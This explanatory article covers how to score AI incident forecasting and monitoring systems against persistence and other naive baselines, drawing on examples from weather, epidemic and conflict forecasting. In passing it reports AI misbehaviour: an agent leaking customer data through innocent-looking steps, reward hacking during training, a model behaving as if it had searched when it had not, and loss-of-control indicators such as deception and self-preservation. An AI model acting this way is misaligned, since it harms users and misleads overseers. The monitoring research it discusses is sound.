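# Scoring AI incident early warning systems when predicting the status quo dominates accuracy

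## What AI incident early warning systems forecast

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on broader definitions, comes close to causing it. For example, a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian, or a software agent might email confidential records to a stranger. An early warning system estimates the probability that a harmful event or a change for the worse will happen within a set period. The set period lets anyone check a forecast such as "a 20% chance of a leak next week" against that week's logs. Without one, a forecast such as "this deployment will leak data at some point" could never be shown to be wrong.

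Evaluators score an early warning system by collecting many of its forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Most deployments have no incident in most weeks, so a forecaster who always predicts "same as last week" will nearly always be right but will never give early warning of an incident.

### Detection and forecasting

AI providers already monitor their systems in several layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it works, slower classifiers that recheck flagged conversations, and periodic log reviews. These are all detection methods, used to find out whether an output is harmful now or an incident has already occurred. Forecasting means predicting whether a harmful event will happen in the next period.

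Detection and forecasting can give different results on the same case. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as file search and email) whose user wants a summary of customer feedback sent to the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service, with raw customer data still in it. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so a detector that checks the steps one at a time may well approve all of them. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of the leak at the second or third step, before anything harmful has happened. *PrefixGuard* (2026) illustrates the difference with an aircraft's black box, which investigators use afterwards, and a cockpit alarm, which sounds while the pilot can still act.

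Skill at detecting incidents does not fully carry over to forecasting them. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), measures of an agent's uncertainty distinguished failing runs from successful ones clearly near the end of the run but poorly before then, partly because agents often switch lines of search midway. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), language models struggled to predict whether a run would end in an unethical act when they saw only its innocent-looking opening.

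Forecasting does depend on detection in one respect, because a forecast can be scored only if somebody notices the outcome. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### The kinds of system

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat incident records the way epidemiologists treat case reports. They correct the counts in a public incident database for the delay between event and report (170 days on average for self-driving cars), for growth in use, and for surges of media attention. They then try to place each type of incident in one of six phases, which run from no known occurrence, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to a steady level that safeguards may or may not contain. The forecast is a table giving the probability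 that a type of incident in each phase will stay there or move to each of the others. In their made-up example, a type now in the "rare" phase has a 65% chance of staying there and a 30% chance of passing into rapid expansion. They concluded that statistical pipelines like theirs are inadequate for judging risk unless a panel of experts makes the final decision. Simpler statistical forecasts, one of them a hackathon entry, just extrapolate the counts.

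Other systems forecast probabilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard, updated weekly, for which four leading language models research and estimate the probabilities of catastrophes and lesser harms. At the launch, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months was 0.01%. The institute also asks human experts similar questions, as in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

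Developers ask more narrowly how a model will behave once it is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecast was the rate of misbehavior that automated graders found in these replies. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the two rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from hundreds of test queries to failures that might appear only among tens of thousands.

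Forecasts can also be made before a model is trained. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They predict the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Using ten runs of a small model, they predicted the median step for eight untried training set-ups of a larger model with a relative error of 11.3%. They also found that a model that hacks more at the start does not always reach the halfway mark sooner. This matters for forecasts of no change, because they rely on the current level of hacking, which is a poor guide to when that level will change.

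A system can also make its forecast while an agent is in the middle of a task, as with the customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori sort an agent's situation into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the most sensitive data it has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how often agents move from one level to another in a single step, with a separate table of probabilities for each type of task. Multiplying a table by itself gives the chance of a violation within two steps, three steps, and so on, and their monitor raises an alarm when that chance passes a set threshold. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration, the chance stayed below 5% from every level.

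The most ambitious models concern a slow drift towards loss of control. The research group EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* divides the AI labour that builds future AI by whether it cooperates with human oversight, and tracks the uncooperative share over time. EleutherAI presents this as a proof of concept for one component of an early warning system.

Some schemes with "warning" in the name make no forecast in this sense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 and seven indicators, including deception and self-preserving behaviour. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute placed a group of 2026 incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. The rating may be useful for briefing a minister, but it describes what observers have already seen. It includes no probability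 or end date, so no later outcome could show it to be right or wrong. It would become a forecast if the institute added, for instance, a probability of reaching Level 3 within a year.

AI incident forecasting is a young practice. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and find that existing work mostly looks for general patterns and causes in past incidents. They point to epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping as safety-critical fields where forecasting is established. Their open problems include how a forecast could detect signs of new kinds of failure and which of those fields' methods would suit AI.

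### The terms used in scoring

Each forecast covers a *unit-period*, such as one AI deployment in one week. The unit's *state* is its condition during that period, such as "quiet" or "incident", or one of the six phases above. The *base rate* is the share of unit-periods in which the event happens. In Abraham and colleagues' record of self-driving cars, 57% of the 128 months had no incident, so the base rate of months with at least one incident is 43%.

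A *persistence forecast*, or no-change forecast, predicts that every unit will stay in its present state. Williams and colleagues used one as a benchmark, predicting that the new model's rate of each category of misbehaviour would equal the previous model's.

When a system either warns or stays silent, each case ends in one of four ways. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs that it had not learned from, 38 with a violation and 34 without. Their percentages work out to these counts:

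| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor warned** | 36 hits | 4 false alarms |
| **Monitor stayed silent** | 2 misses | 30 correct quiet forecasts |

If the monitor flags the customer-feedback agent and the agent then leaks the data, that is a *hit*. If the monitor gives no warning and the agent leaks the data, that is a *miss*. If the agent would have sent a clean summary, a warning is a *false alarm* and no warning is a *correct quiet forecast*.

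*Precision* is the share of warnings that the event follows, here 36 of 40, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of events that a warning preceded, here 36 of 38, or 94.7%. The warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. Plain accuracy also counts the 30 correct quiet forecasts, which precision and recall leave out, for a total of 66 right answers out of 72.

Probability forecasts need other measures, such as *calibration*, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, incidents should occur in about one in ten of the weeks for which it forecasts a 10% chance. Williams and colleagues check something close to this when they compare forecast rates with real ones. In their worst result, they forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the real figure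 was 35.2.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The monitor's results look excellent, but it is less clear how much they depend on watching the agent. Across all 357 of Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs, every research-and-communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling tasks, compared with 3 or 4% of the tasks in debugging and system administration. A rule that warned about every research-and-communication or data-handling task and no others would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), without using any information about what the agent did. On its test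 runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because its task types were chosen with the results already known.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a similar result for agents that repair software. Before the agent had started, a predictor that used only fixed properties of the task reached an AUROC of 0.841, which is within the range reported for systems that follow the agent's work closely. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure in the right order; guessing gives 0.5. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising which units are usually in trouble, even if it cannot tell when one of them is about to change.

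Williams and colleagues committed in advance to testing their simulation against a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but showed no overall advantage on the score they had chosen beforehand. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. Among the other 9, it came closer in only 3. People who want early warning care mostly about the categories that changed, but an average over all 20 gives nearly half its weight to the rest. In a live deployment, where quiet weeks can far outnumber the others, the quiet weeks would get almost all the weight.

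## Why a forecast of no change scores well

The following example uses invented numbers. A company follows 200 AI deployments for 50 weeks, which makes 10,000 deployment-weeks. A deployment is *active* in a week if it has at least one incident that week, and *quiet* otherwise. At the start of each week, a forecaster knows which deployments were active the week before and predicts which will be active this week. From one week to the next, a quiet deployment has a 1% chance of becoming active (an *onset*), and an active one has a 19% chance of going quiet (an *ending*). Onsets and endings are both *transitions*.

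The number of active deployments stays constant only if onsets equal endings. This happens when 9,500 of the deployment-weeks start quiet and 500 start active, because 1% of the quiet weeks (95) have an onset and 19% of the active weeks (also 95) have an ending.

| | Turns out quiet | Turns out active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts quiet** | 9,405 | 95 onsets | 9,500 |
| **Starts active** | 95 endings | 405 | 500 |
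| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The persistence forecast is right about the 9,405 cases that stay quiet and the 405 that stay active, so its accuracy is 98.1% (9,810 of 10,000). Of its 500 forecasts of an incident, 405 come true, so its precision is 81%. It also predicts 405 of the 500 actual incident weeks, so its recall is 81% too. It misses all 95 onsets because it forecasts an incident only where one is already under way.

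A manager who saw only those three percentages might well buy the system, even though last week's incident log already contains everything the manager would learn from it.

Suppose that a monitor copies the persistence forecast but also flags 257 of the quiet weeks, and that 57 of those flags are right. It then catches 60% of the 95 onsets. This is much better than chance, since 257 quiet weeks picked at random would contain two or three onsets. But the monitor also makes 200 new false alarms, still misses 38 onsets and, like persistence, gets the 95 endings wrong. That makes 333 errors, which brings its accuracy down to 96.7%.

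| Forecast | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quiet | 95.0% | no warnings | 0% | 0 of 95 |
| Persistence | 98.1% | 81% | 81% | 0 of 95 |
| Monitor | 96.7% | 61% | 92% | 57 of 95 |

Whether 57 early warnings are worth 200 false alarms depends on how much harm an incident does and how much a false alarm does, but accuracy counts every error the same.

### The general rule

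A forecast of no change is wrong exactly when a unit changes state, so its accuracy is 100% minus the share of cases with a transition. Each week, an inactive unit has a chance *p* of an onset and an active unit has a chance *e* of an ending. When the share of active cases is steady over time, it equals *p*/(*p* + *e*), and the share of cases with a transition is 2*pe*/(*p* + *e*). With *p* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.19, transitions occur in 0.0038/0.20, or 1.9%, of cases, so the forecast is 98.1% accurate.

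The precision and recall of persistence have even less to do with foresight. In a steady record, both equal 1 − *e*, the chance that an active deployment stays active. The 81% in the example therefore measures only how long incidents last, which is about five weeks on average. Persistence is more accurate than "always quiet" whenever an active deployment is more likely than not to stay active (*e* < 1/2).

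An evaluator can also raise the accuracy of persistence on the same deployments by using shorter forecast periods. If the evaluator scored the record daily and it still contained 190 transitions, there would be 70,000 cases and persistence would be right in 99.7% of them. A headline accuracy therefore means little unless readers know how long the forecast period was and how often units changed state.

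It is hard for a real warning system to beat a forecast of no change on accuracy, because flagging a quiet week raises accuracy only if the flag is more likely than not to be right. With an onset rate of 1%, the weeks the monitor flagged would have to be more than 50 times as likely to have an onset as the average quiet week. They were 22 times as likely, which would be very useful to anyone deciding which deployments to inspect, but the flags still lowered the monitor's accuracy. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would predict no onset even for a deployment known to have a 40% chance of one.

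### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Weather forecasters met a version of this problem in the 19th century. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructed the episode from the original papers. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental program of tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. The pooled results were as follows:

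| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in the same journal. Finley had scored forecasts of no tornado as though they were as hard to get right as forecasts of a tornado. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

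Finley's forecasts were much better than that comparison makes them look. He warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, compared with 1.8% of all occasions in the record. Like the invented monitor, he lost accuracy by giving warnings that would usually prove false.

Gilbert proposed a better measure, which ignores correct forecasts of no tornado. He divided the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. He then corrected for chance. A hundred warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes, and subtracting 1.8 from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on this measure.

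Gilbert's corrected measure accounts for rare events but not for lasting ones. In the running example, it gives persistence 0.67 and the monitor only 0.56, so the forecast that catches no onset still scores higher. A tornado is usually gone before the next forecast, so Finley's rival had nothing to gain from copying the last observation. An AI incident that lasts five weeks gives persistence about four easy hits, far more than chance would explain.

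The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested another measure that autumn. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast one, which gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Peirce's measure ranks the monitor (0.89) above persistence (0.80), but 0.80 out of a possible 1 is still a high score for a system that has never warned of anything new.

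Some forecasters who joined the argument later came closer to identifying the problem with persistence. H. H. Clayton complained in 1891 that the percentage of successes is a poor guide to a forecaster's ability because it is higher when the weather is settled than when it changes often. A year later H. A. Hazen wrote that "one who foresees the changes best will make the best forecasts".

### Kinds of naive forecast

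"Things will go on as they are" can mean several different forecasts. Four of them give a chance of an incident for each deployment in the running example:

| Naive forecast | If quiet now | If active now |
|---|---|---|
| Always quiet | 0% | 0% |
| Last value (persistence) | 0% | 100% |
| Base rate | 5% | 5% |
| Fixed transition rates | 1% | 81% |

Weather forecasters call their equivalent of the base-rate forecast *climatology*. The fixed-rates forecast uses the deployment's current state and how often deployments in that state have changed in the past. Abraham and colleagues' table of moves between incident phases works this way. Conflict forecasters also use a benchmark built from the past 12 months.

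The fixed-rates forecast is the most awkward of the four to compete with. It is perfectly calibrated in the example, since onsets follow 1% of quiet weeks, and its Brier score is slightly better than that of persistence. But it gives every quiet deployment the same 1% probability, so a safety team with time to inspect ten of them would have to choose at random. Converting its probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts at a 50% cutoff gives exactly the same forecasts as persistence.

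A fifth naive forecast, "same growth as before", applies to totals. If the number of active deployments rose from 400 to 500 last year, it predicts 625 for next year.

Evaluators also need to define the "last value" that a no-change forecast repeats. Forecasters of next month's average oil price have usually used last month's average. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) shows that if price movements are unpredictable, the best forecast is the last *daily* price, because a monthly average includes older prices. For economic series averaged in this way, the switch can make the benchmark up to 45% more accurate, and a model that used to beat "no change" may no longer do so. An evaluator of monthly AI incident rates faces a similar choice between last month's average and last week's figure, although a single week's figure is noisy when incidents are few.

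Forecasts that give a range of outcomes need a benchmark that gives a range too. The US forecasting hubs for influenza and COVID-19 use a baseline whose middle value is the latest count and whose spread comes from the size of past weekly changes, as *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* explains.

### Skill scores

Evaluators compare a forecast with a naive one by means of a *skill score*, which gives the improvement over the benchmark as a share of the largest possible improvement. For any measure of error on which a perfect forecast scores zero, the formula is

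skill = (benchmark's error − forecast's error) / benchmark's error

A perfect forecast has 100% skill, one no better than the benchmark has 0%, and a worse one has negative skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of weather-forecast evaluators, lists random chance, persistence and climatology as the usual benchmarks.

The skill score depends heavily on which of these benchmarks the evaluator picks. The monitor in the running example makes 333 errors and "always quiet" makes 500, so the monitor's skill against "always quiet" is 167/500, or 33%. Persistence makes 190 errors, so the monitor's skill against it is −75%. Readers can't tell from either score that the monitor caught 60% of the onsets, because both scores, like accuracy, weight all errors equally.

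Finley's record shows the same pattern. Against constant forecasts of no tornado, his skill is (51 − 95)/51, or −86%. Against random guesses with the same number of warnings, it is about 36%, as the mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated in 1888. But Doolittle thought it senseless to average the successes of two such different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing the effect of chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

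Later forecasters have often chosen a benchmark without much thought. Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015), in *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, reviewed 120 papers on probabilistic river forecasting. They found that 31% used climatology as the benchmark, 8% used persistence, and 19% did not explicitly consider a benchmark. They then tested 23 benchmarks on the European Flood Awareness System to find the hardest to beat. The system's operators had been using long-term averages of river flow, which were very easy to beat and so made the forecasts look more skillful than they were.

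The benchmark that was hardest to beat overall in that trial assumed the weather would not change and used a river model to calculate how the river would respond to the latest rainfall and temperature. The equivalent for AI would hold usage and the mix of tasks at this week's values and calculate the incidents that would normally follow. This benchmark might also be hard to beat, since the type of task alone predicted most of the violations by Dhodapkar and Pishori's agents.

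*Mind the Baseline* compares ten ways of building a baseline, using forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. Between 10% and 93% of the influenza models beat the baseline, depending on which one was used. The choice of baseline also changed how the models ranked, and no baseline met all the criteria for a good one.

A persistence forecast, which predicts no change, can be hard to beat even when a lot is happening. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* reports that only 7 of 22 models that forecast US COVID-19 cases in real time between July 2020 and December 2021 did better than a persistence baseline.

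### When the counts are rising

The running example assumes a steady number of incidents, but reported AI incidents have been rising fast. When a count is rising, "no change" could mean that the count stays where it is or that it keeps growing at the same rate, and the choice between them can reverse the verdict on a forecast.

A team won an AI forecasting hackathon in 2025 with a forecast based on yearly totals from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, allowing the trend's slope to change in 2021 and giving recent years more weight. A second model divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. The central forecast was 302 incidents in 2025 and 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

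The team tested the model on 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time fitting it only to earlier years. It predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the database held 98, 149 and 215, so the model's average error was 15.7 incidents a year. The naive baseline, which took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by the average recent growth rate, had an average error of 26.4, which gives the model a skill of 41%.

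That 41% depends on a single year. The baseline was closer than the model in both 2022 and 2023, and lost on average only because it predicted 160 for 2024, when the count was 215. Its forecast lagged by about a year because it averaged 2021, 2022 and 2023, which gives roughly the level for 2022, and then added only one year's growth. The team also adjusted the width of the model's 90% ranges until they covered all three test years, so that coverage is weak evidence that the ranges will cover later years.

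Two simpler benchmarks can be calculated from the team's own counts. "Last value" repeats the previous year's total, and "same growth" multiplies that total by the previous year's growth factor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has since reported a total of 362 for 2025.

| Forecast | For 2024 (outcome 215) | For 2025 (outcome 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 149, off by 66 | 215, off by 147 |
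| Same growth | 227, off by 12 | 310, off by 52 |
| Hackathon model | 204, off by 11 | 302, off by 60 |

The regression's skill against the last-value forecast was 83% for 2024 and 59% for 2025. Its skill against the same-growth forecast, which takes only one multiplication, was about 5% for 2024 and −16% for 2025. The same-growth forecast therefore did about as well as the regression in the first year and slightly better in the second.

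The 2025 figures are a little rough because the database's editors keep adding old cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years change, and Stanford HAI now gives 233 incidents for 2024, where the team had 215. A forecast that repeats the previous year's value does badly with either total. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

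In terms of growth, the model's longer forecast predicts the status quo. The team presented it as a six- to elevenfold rise in five years, but its central path, from 302 to 1,902, works out at about 44% growth a year, matching the 44% growth in the team's counts from 2023 to 2024. The forecast may well prove right, and it would be useful to a regulator planning its staffing. But it gives no warning of a year in which growth speeds up or stops, or of a new kind of incident.

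"Same growth" is not always a tougher benchmark than "last value", but it was for German COVID-19 deaths in the autumn of 2020, which rose fairly steadily. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared both benchmarks with forecasts from 13 research teams over ten weeks. It scored each forecast by how far its range of likely values lay from the outcome and how wide that range was, with lower scores better. For German deaths one week ahead, last value scored 263, same growth 134, and the median of the teams' forecasts 135. The median therefore had a skill of 49% against last value and none against same growth.

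German *cases* leveled off for about half of the same period, which is what the last value benchmark always predicts. Two weeks ahead, last value scored 25,543 and same growth scored 26,195, so same growth was now the weaker benchmark. The median of the teams' forecasts scored 25,017, barely better than either. Many of the models kept predicting growth in early November, after it had slowed.

Bracher and colleagues had named only last value as a benchmark in advance, and added the growth benchmark when they saw they needed something simple but less naive. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a set of guidelines for the field, calls for forecasters to compare their results with a benchmark where they can and to justify their choice of comparator. For AI incident totals, a sensible minimum would be to report skill against both last value and same growth,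 since nobody knows beforehand whether the next year's total will level off or rise again.

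## Defining onsets, escalations and the cases at risk

A score for anticipating change depends on what the evaluator counts as a change. In the running example, an onset was any incident in a deployment that had been quiet the week before. If the rule had required four quiet weeks instead of one, some of the 95 onsets might have counted as continuations of earlier trouble, and the monitor's recall could have differed from 60% even with the same incidents and warnings.

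### The definitions

An *onset* is an incident in a unit that has had none for at least *g* periods, where the evaluator chooses *g*. An incident after a shorter gap belongs to the same episode as the one before it. An *ending* is the first of at least *g* quiet periods after an incident. If *g* is four weeks, evaluators can confirm an ending only after four quiet weeks, but they can identify an onset as soon as they learn of the incident.

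An onset is a *recurrence*, or relapse, if the unit has had an earlier episode, and a *first onset* if it has not. In practice, a first onset is one with no earlier episode since the record began.

An *escalation* is a rise in severity, by at least a stated amount over a stated time, in a unit that already has incidents. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), who forecast the course of armed conflicts from news reports in *From newswire to nexus*, however, count every onset as an escalation, though not every escalation as an onset. They note that some writers use the word only for the move into a first outbreak. They sort conflicts into four states: escalation, reduction, plateau and no conflict. Earlier attempts to infer such states from monthly death counts went wrong because one bad month looks like an escalation followed at once by a de-escalation, so they first fit a smooth long-term trend.

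### One timeline, two definitions

Suppose that a system can issue a warning at the start of each week, covering that week only, and that one deployment has this record:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | | | | | ● | | ● | | ● | | | | | ● |
| **Warning** | | | | | | | ▲ | | ▲ | | ▲ | | | ▲ |

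If one quiet week is enough for a new onset, the deployment has four onsets, in weeks 5, 7, 9 and 14. The system warned of all but the first, so its recall is 75%. If an onset requires four quiet weeks beforehand, the incidents in weeks 7 and 9 belong to the episode that began in week 5, and only weeks 5 and 14 are onsets. The system missed the one in week 5, so its recall falls to 50%.

No value of *g* is correct in general, but the user's routine may suggest one. For example, if a response team stands down after two quiet weeks, an incident in the third week is a new event for that team because it has to mobilize again.

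The width of the forecast window also affects whether a warning is correct. The warning in week 11 is a false alarm if it covers one week, but correct if it covers four, because the wider window includes the incident in week 14. That incident then has two correct warnings, and the evaluator must decide whether to count them as one hit or two. For recall, they must count as one, since only one incident happened.

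Wider windows also make warnings more likely to come true by chance. In the running example, a quiet deployment has a 1% chance of an onset in the next week and a 3.9% chance in the next four weeks, so random warnings would come true about four times as often with the four-week window. Comparing the precision of systems with different windows therefore makes little sense.

### The at-risk set

Only a quiet unit can have an onset. The *at-risk set* consists of the units that are quiet at the time of the forecast and could have an onset within the window. In the running example, it contains the 9,500 deployment-weeks that start quiet. It excludes the other 500, including all 405 for which the persistence forecast correctly predicted an incident.

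A stricter definition of onset shrinks the set of cases at risk. With one-week forecasts and a four-week gap, the deployment in the timeline was not at risk in weeks 7, 9 or 11, because it had been quiet for only one week each time. The warnings in those weeks therefore don't count as hits or false alarms. Precision rises from 75% to 100%, because the one remaining warning is a hit, but recall falls.

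The evaluator must decide which deployments were at risk using only what the forecaster could have known. If an investigation in week 10 uncovers a leak from week 3, the deployment was in hindsight active in week 3. But the forecaster at the start of week 4 saw a quiet deployment, so the evaluator should score the forecast as one made for a quiet deployment. (Late discoveries also change the outcomes, which is a separate problem.) Choosing cases by how they turned out is even worse than classifying them in hindsight, because an evaluator who keeps only the deployments that eventually had an incident discards the false alarms on all the others.

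### First outbreaks and relapses

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021), almost 90% of conflict onsets came within two years of the previous conflict. The paper forecasts conflict month by month in more than 190 countries, using a database of deaths in organised violence. It counts a month as violent if there was at least one such death, and leaves out the later months of any conflict already under way, which gives 2,112 onsets. The chance of renewed violence was close to 40% just after a conflict had stopped. After two years of peace the monthly risk was about 0.5%, and after ten years about 0.2%. The definition explains part of this pattern, because after a single month without a death, the next death counts as a new onset.

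Mueller and Rauh's "hard problem" is forecasting outbreaks in countries that have had no such deaths for at least ten years. One of these countries may have fought a war eleven years earlier, so the outbreak need not be its first.

They compared three models. The first used only the history of violence, in the form of three numbers: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The second used the topics of more than four million newspaper articles, and the third used both. Each forecast drew only on data from before the month in question. These are the AUROC scores, where guessing gives 0.5:

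| Model | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| History of violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

When all cases were scored, adding four million articles to three numbers about past violence did not improve the forecasts. On the hard cases, forecasts from past violence alone were no better than guessing (the 95% interval for their score ran from 0.44 to 0.63), and the combined model's score came entirely from the text. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism before hard outbreaks as in peaceful months. Both columns are based on the same forecasts, scored on different sets of cases, and someone who saw only the first column would have concluded that the text was useless.

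Mueller and Rauh argue for focusing on the hard cases, because policymakers already know that a country just out of a war is in danger, and because one outbreak can begin a long cycle of relapses. That seems right for prevention, but it is less convincing for an agency that has to divide peacekeepers among countries that have just stopped fighting, because the agency needs to rank those countries by their risk of relapse. Reporting results separately for the hard cases and for countries just out of a war would serve both purposes.

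The monitor in the running example could have the same weakness. The 1% chance of an onset is an average over all quiet deployments. Suppose that 257 of the 9,500 quiet weeks came soon after a deployment's last incident, and that 57 of the 95 onsets happened in those weeks. A rule that flagged every deployment with a recent incident would then have 57 hits and 200 false alarms, the same as the monitor. It would miss the other 38 onsets, which happened in the remaining 9,243 weeks at a rate of about 0.4%. Both would have an onset recall of 60%, and only splitting the results by recent history could show whether the monitor caught any onsets that the rule missed.

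Mueller and Rauh's case studies also show how much a forecast's score depends on how severe an event must be to count. Their estimate of the risk in Lesotho rose during the political crisis of 2014, which included gunfire and what some called a coup attempt. The database has no deaths there for that year, so the warning counted as a false alarm. Belarus, where the database records violence in August 2020, counted as a miss.

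The drawback of a higher severity threshold is that it restores some of the advantage persistence lost when the evaluator removed the active units. When Mueller and Rauh redefined an outbreak as a month with at least 50 deaths, they added the current number of deaths as a predictor, because low-level violence is a strong sign that worse is coming. Countries with a little fighting count as "quiet" under this definition, and a forecaster can do well just by flagging them. Similarly, an evaluator who counts only serious leaks may find that deployments with many small leaks are easy to flag.

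More recent conflict models still predict new outbreaks poorly. Croicu and von der Maase write that models built on past violence have "no ability to predict when new conflicts will appear" or when existing ones will end. They instead train language models on news about particular armed groups. But they tested this approach on the 25 pairs of opponents with the most news coverage in the second half of 2021, so the results show how well it predicts the course of well-known conflicts and provide little evidence about outbreaks between parties that had not drawn attention.

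*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) forecasts deaths by searching history for conflicts that spread in a similar pattern. The model covers only zones with deaths in the previous 12 months, each a cluster of map squares about 55 km across. These zones contain 99% of the deaths and 94% of the squares with any deaths, but both figures are shares of past violence. The model makes no forecast for places far from recent fighting, so it cannot warn of an outbreak there, however well it scores inside the zones.

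### Matching warnings to events

A system that forecasts daily can warn of the same event many times. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for scoring such a system, using four years of daily records from one vineyard. Its "risk days" for mildew come from fungicide treatment records, so an onset marks the start of a round of treatment rather than a confirmed infection. AI incident logs can have a similar problem if they record when staff opened a ticket rather than when the incident began.

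An event in their study is the first risk day after at least five clear ones. On each clear day, a model estimates whether an event will begin three to seven days later. They leave out days whose status is unknown instead of treating them as clear. (Mueller and Rauh had to assume that a month with no recorded deaths was peaceful, and most AI incident databases would require the same assumption.)

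*Event recall* is the share of events with at least one alert in the valid interval, which runs from seven to three days before the event. Further alerts for the same event don't raise recall. *Lead time* runs from the earliest valid alert to the event, so it always lies between three and seven days. Dimitrovski and colleagues average it over detected events only, so a system could detect only one event in eight and still have an excellent mean lead time.

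Alerts on consecutive days form one *alarm episode*. An episode with at least one valid alert is a success. An episode with no valid alert is a near miss if its alerts miss the valid interval by no more than two days, and a strict false alarm otherwise.

Two versions of a simple logistic regression each caught five of the eight events in the test year, so they would tie if scored on event recall alone. The version that used only the calendar produced 31 days of alerts and two strictly false episodes. The version that used only the weather produced 71 days of alerts and 15 false episodes.

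Grouping alerts into episodes, however, can make a system that alerts constantly score well. A system that issued an alert on every clear day would catch all eight events with the longest possible lead time. Each unbroken run of alerts leading up to an event would count as one successful episode, so the system would have almost no false ones. Only the number of alert days would reveal the problem, so evaluators should always report it too.

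The test year had nine events with a gap of three clear days, eight with a gap of five and three with a gap of seven. Dimitrovski and colleagues retrained a tree-based model for each definition, and it caught six of nine, six of eight and two of three events. With only three events, each miss lowers recall by 33 percentage points.

High event recall did not require any insight into mildew either. A table of how often events had begun in each calendar month predicted six of the eight events, and the best models, which also used only the date, predicted seven. Removing the active days stops the persistence forecast from scoring well, but a forecast of "same time as last year" can still do well. AI incidents could also follow regular patterns over time, for instance around model releases.

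### The rise in Japanese breach reports

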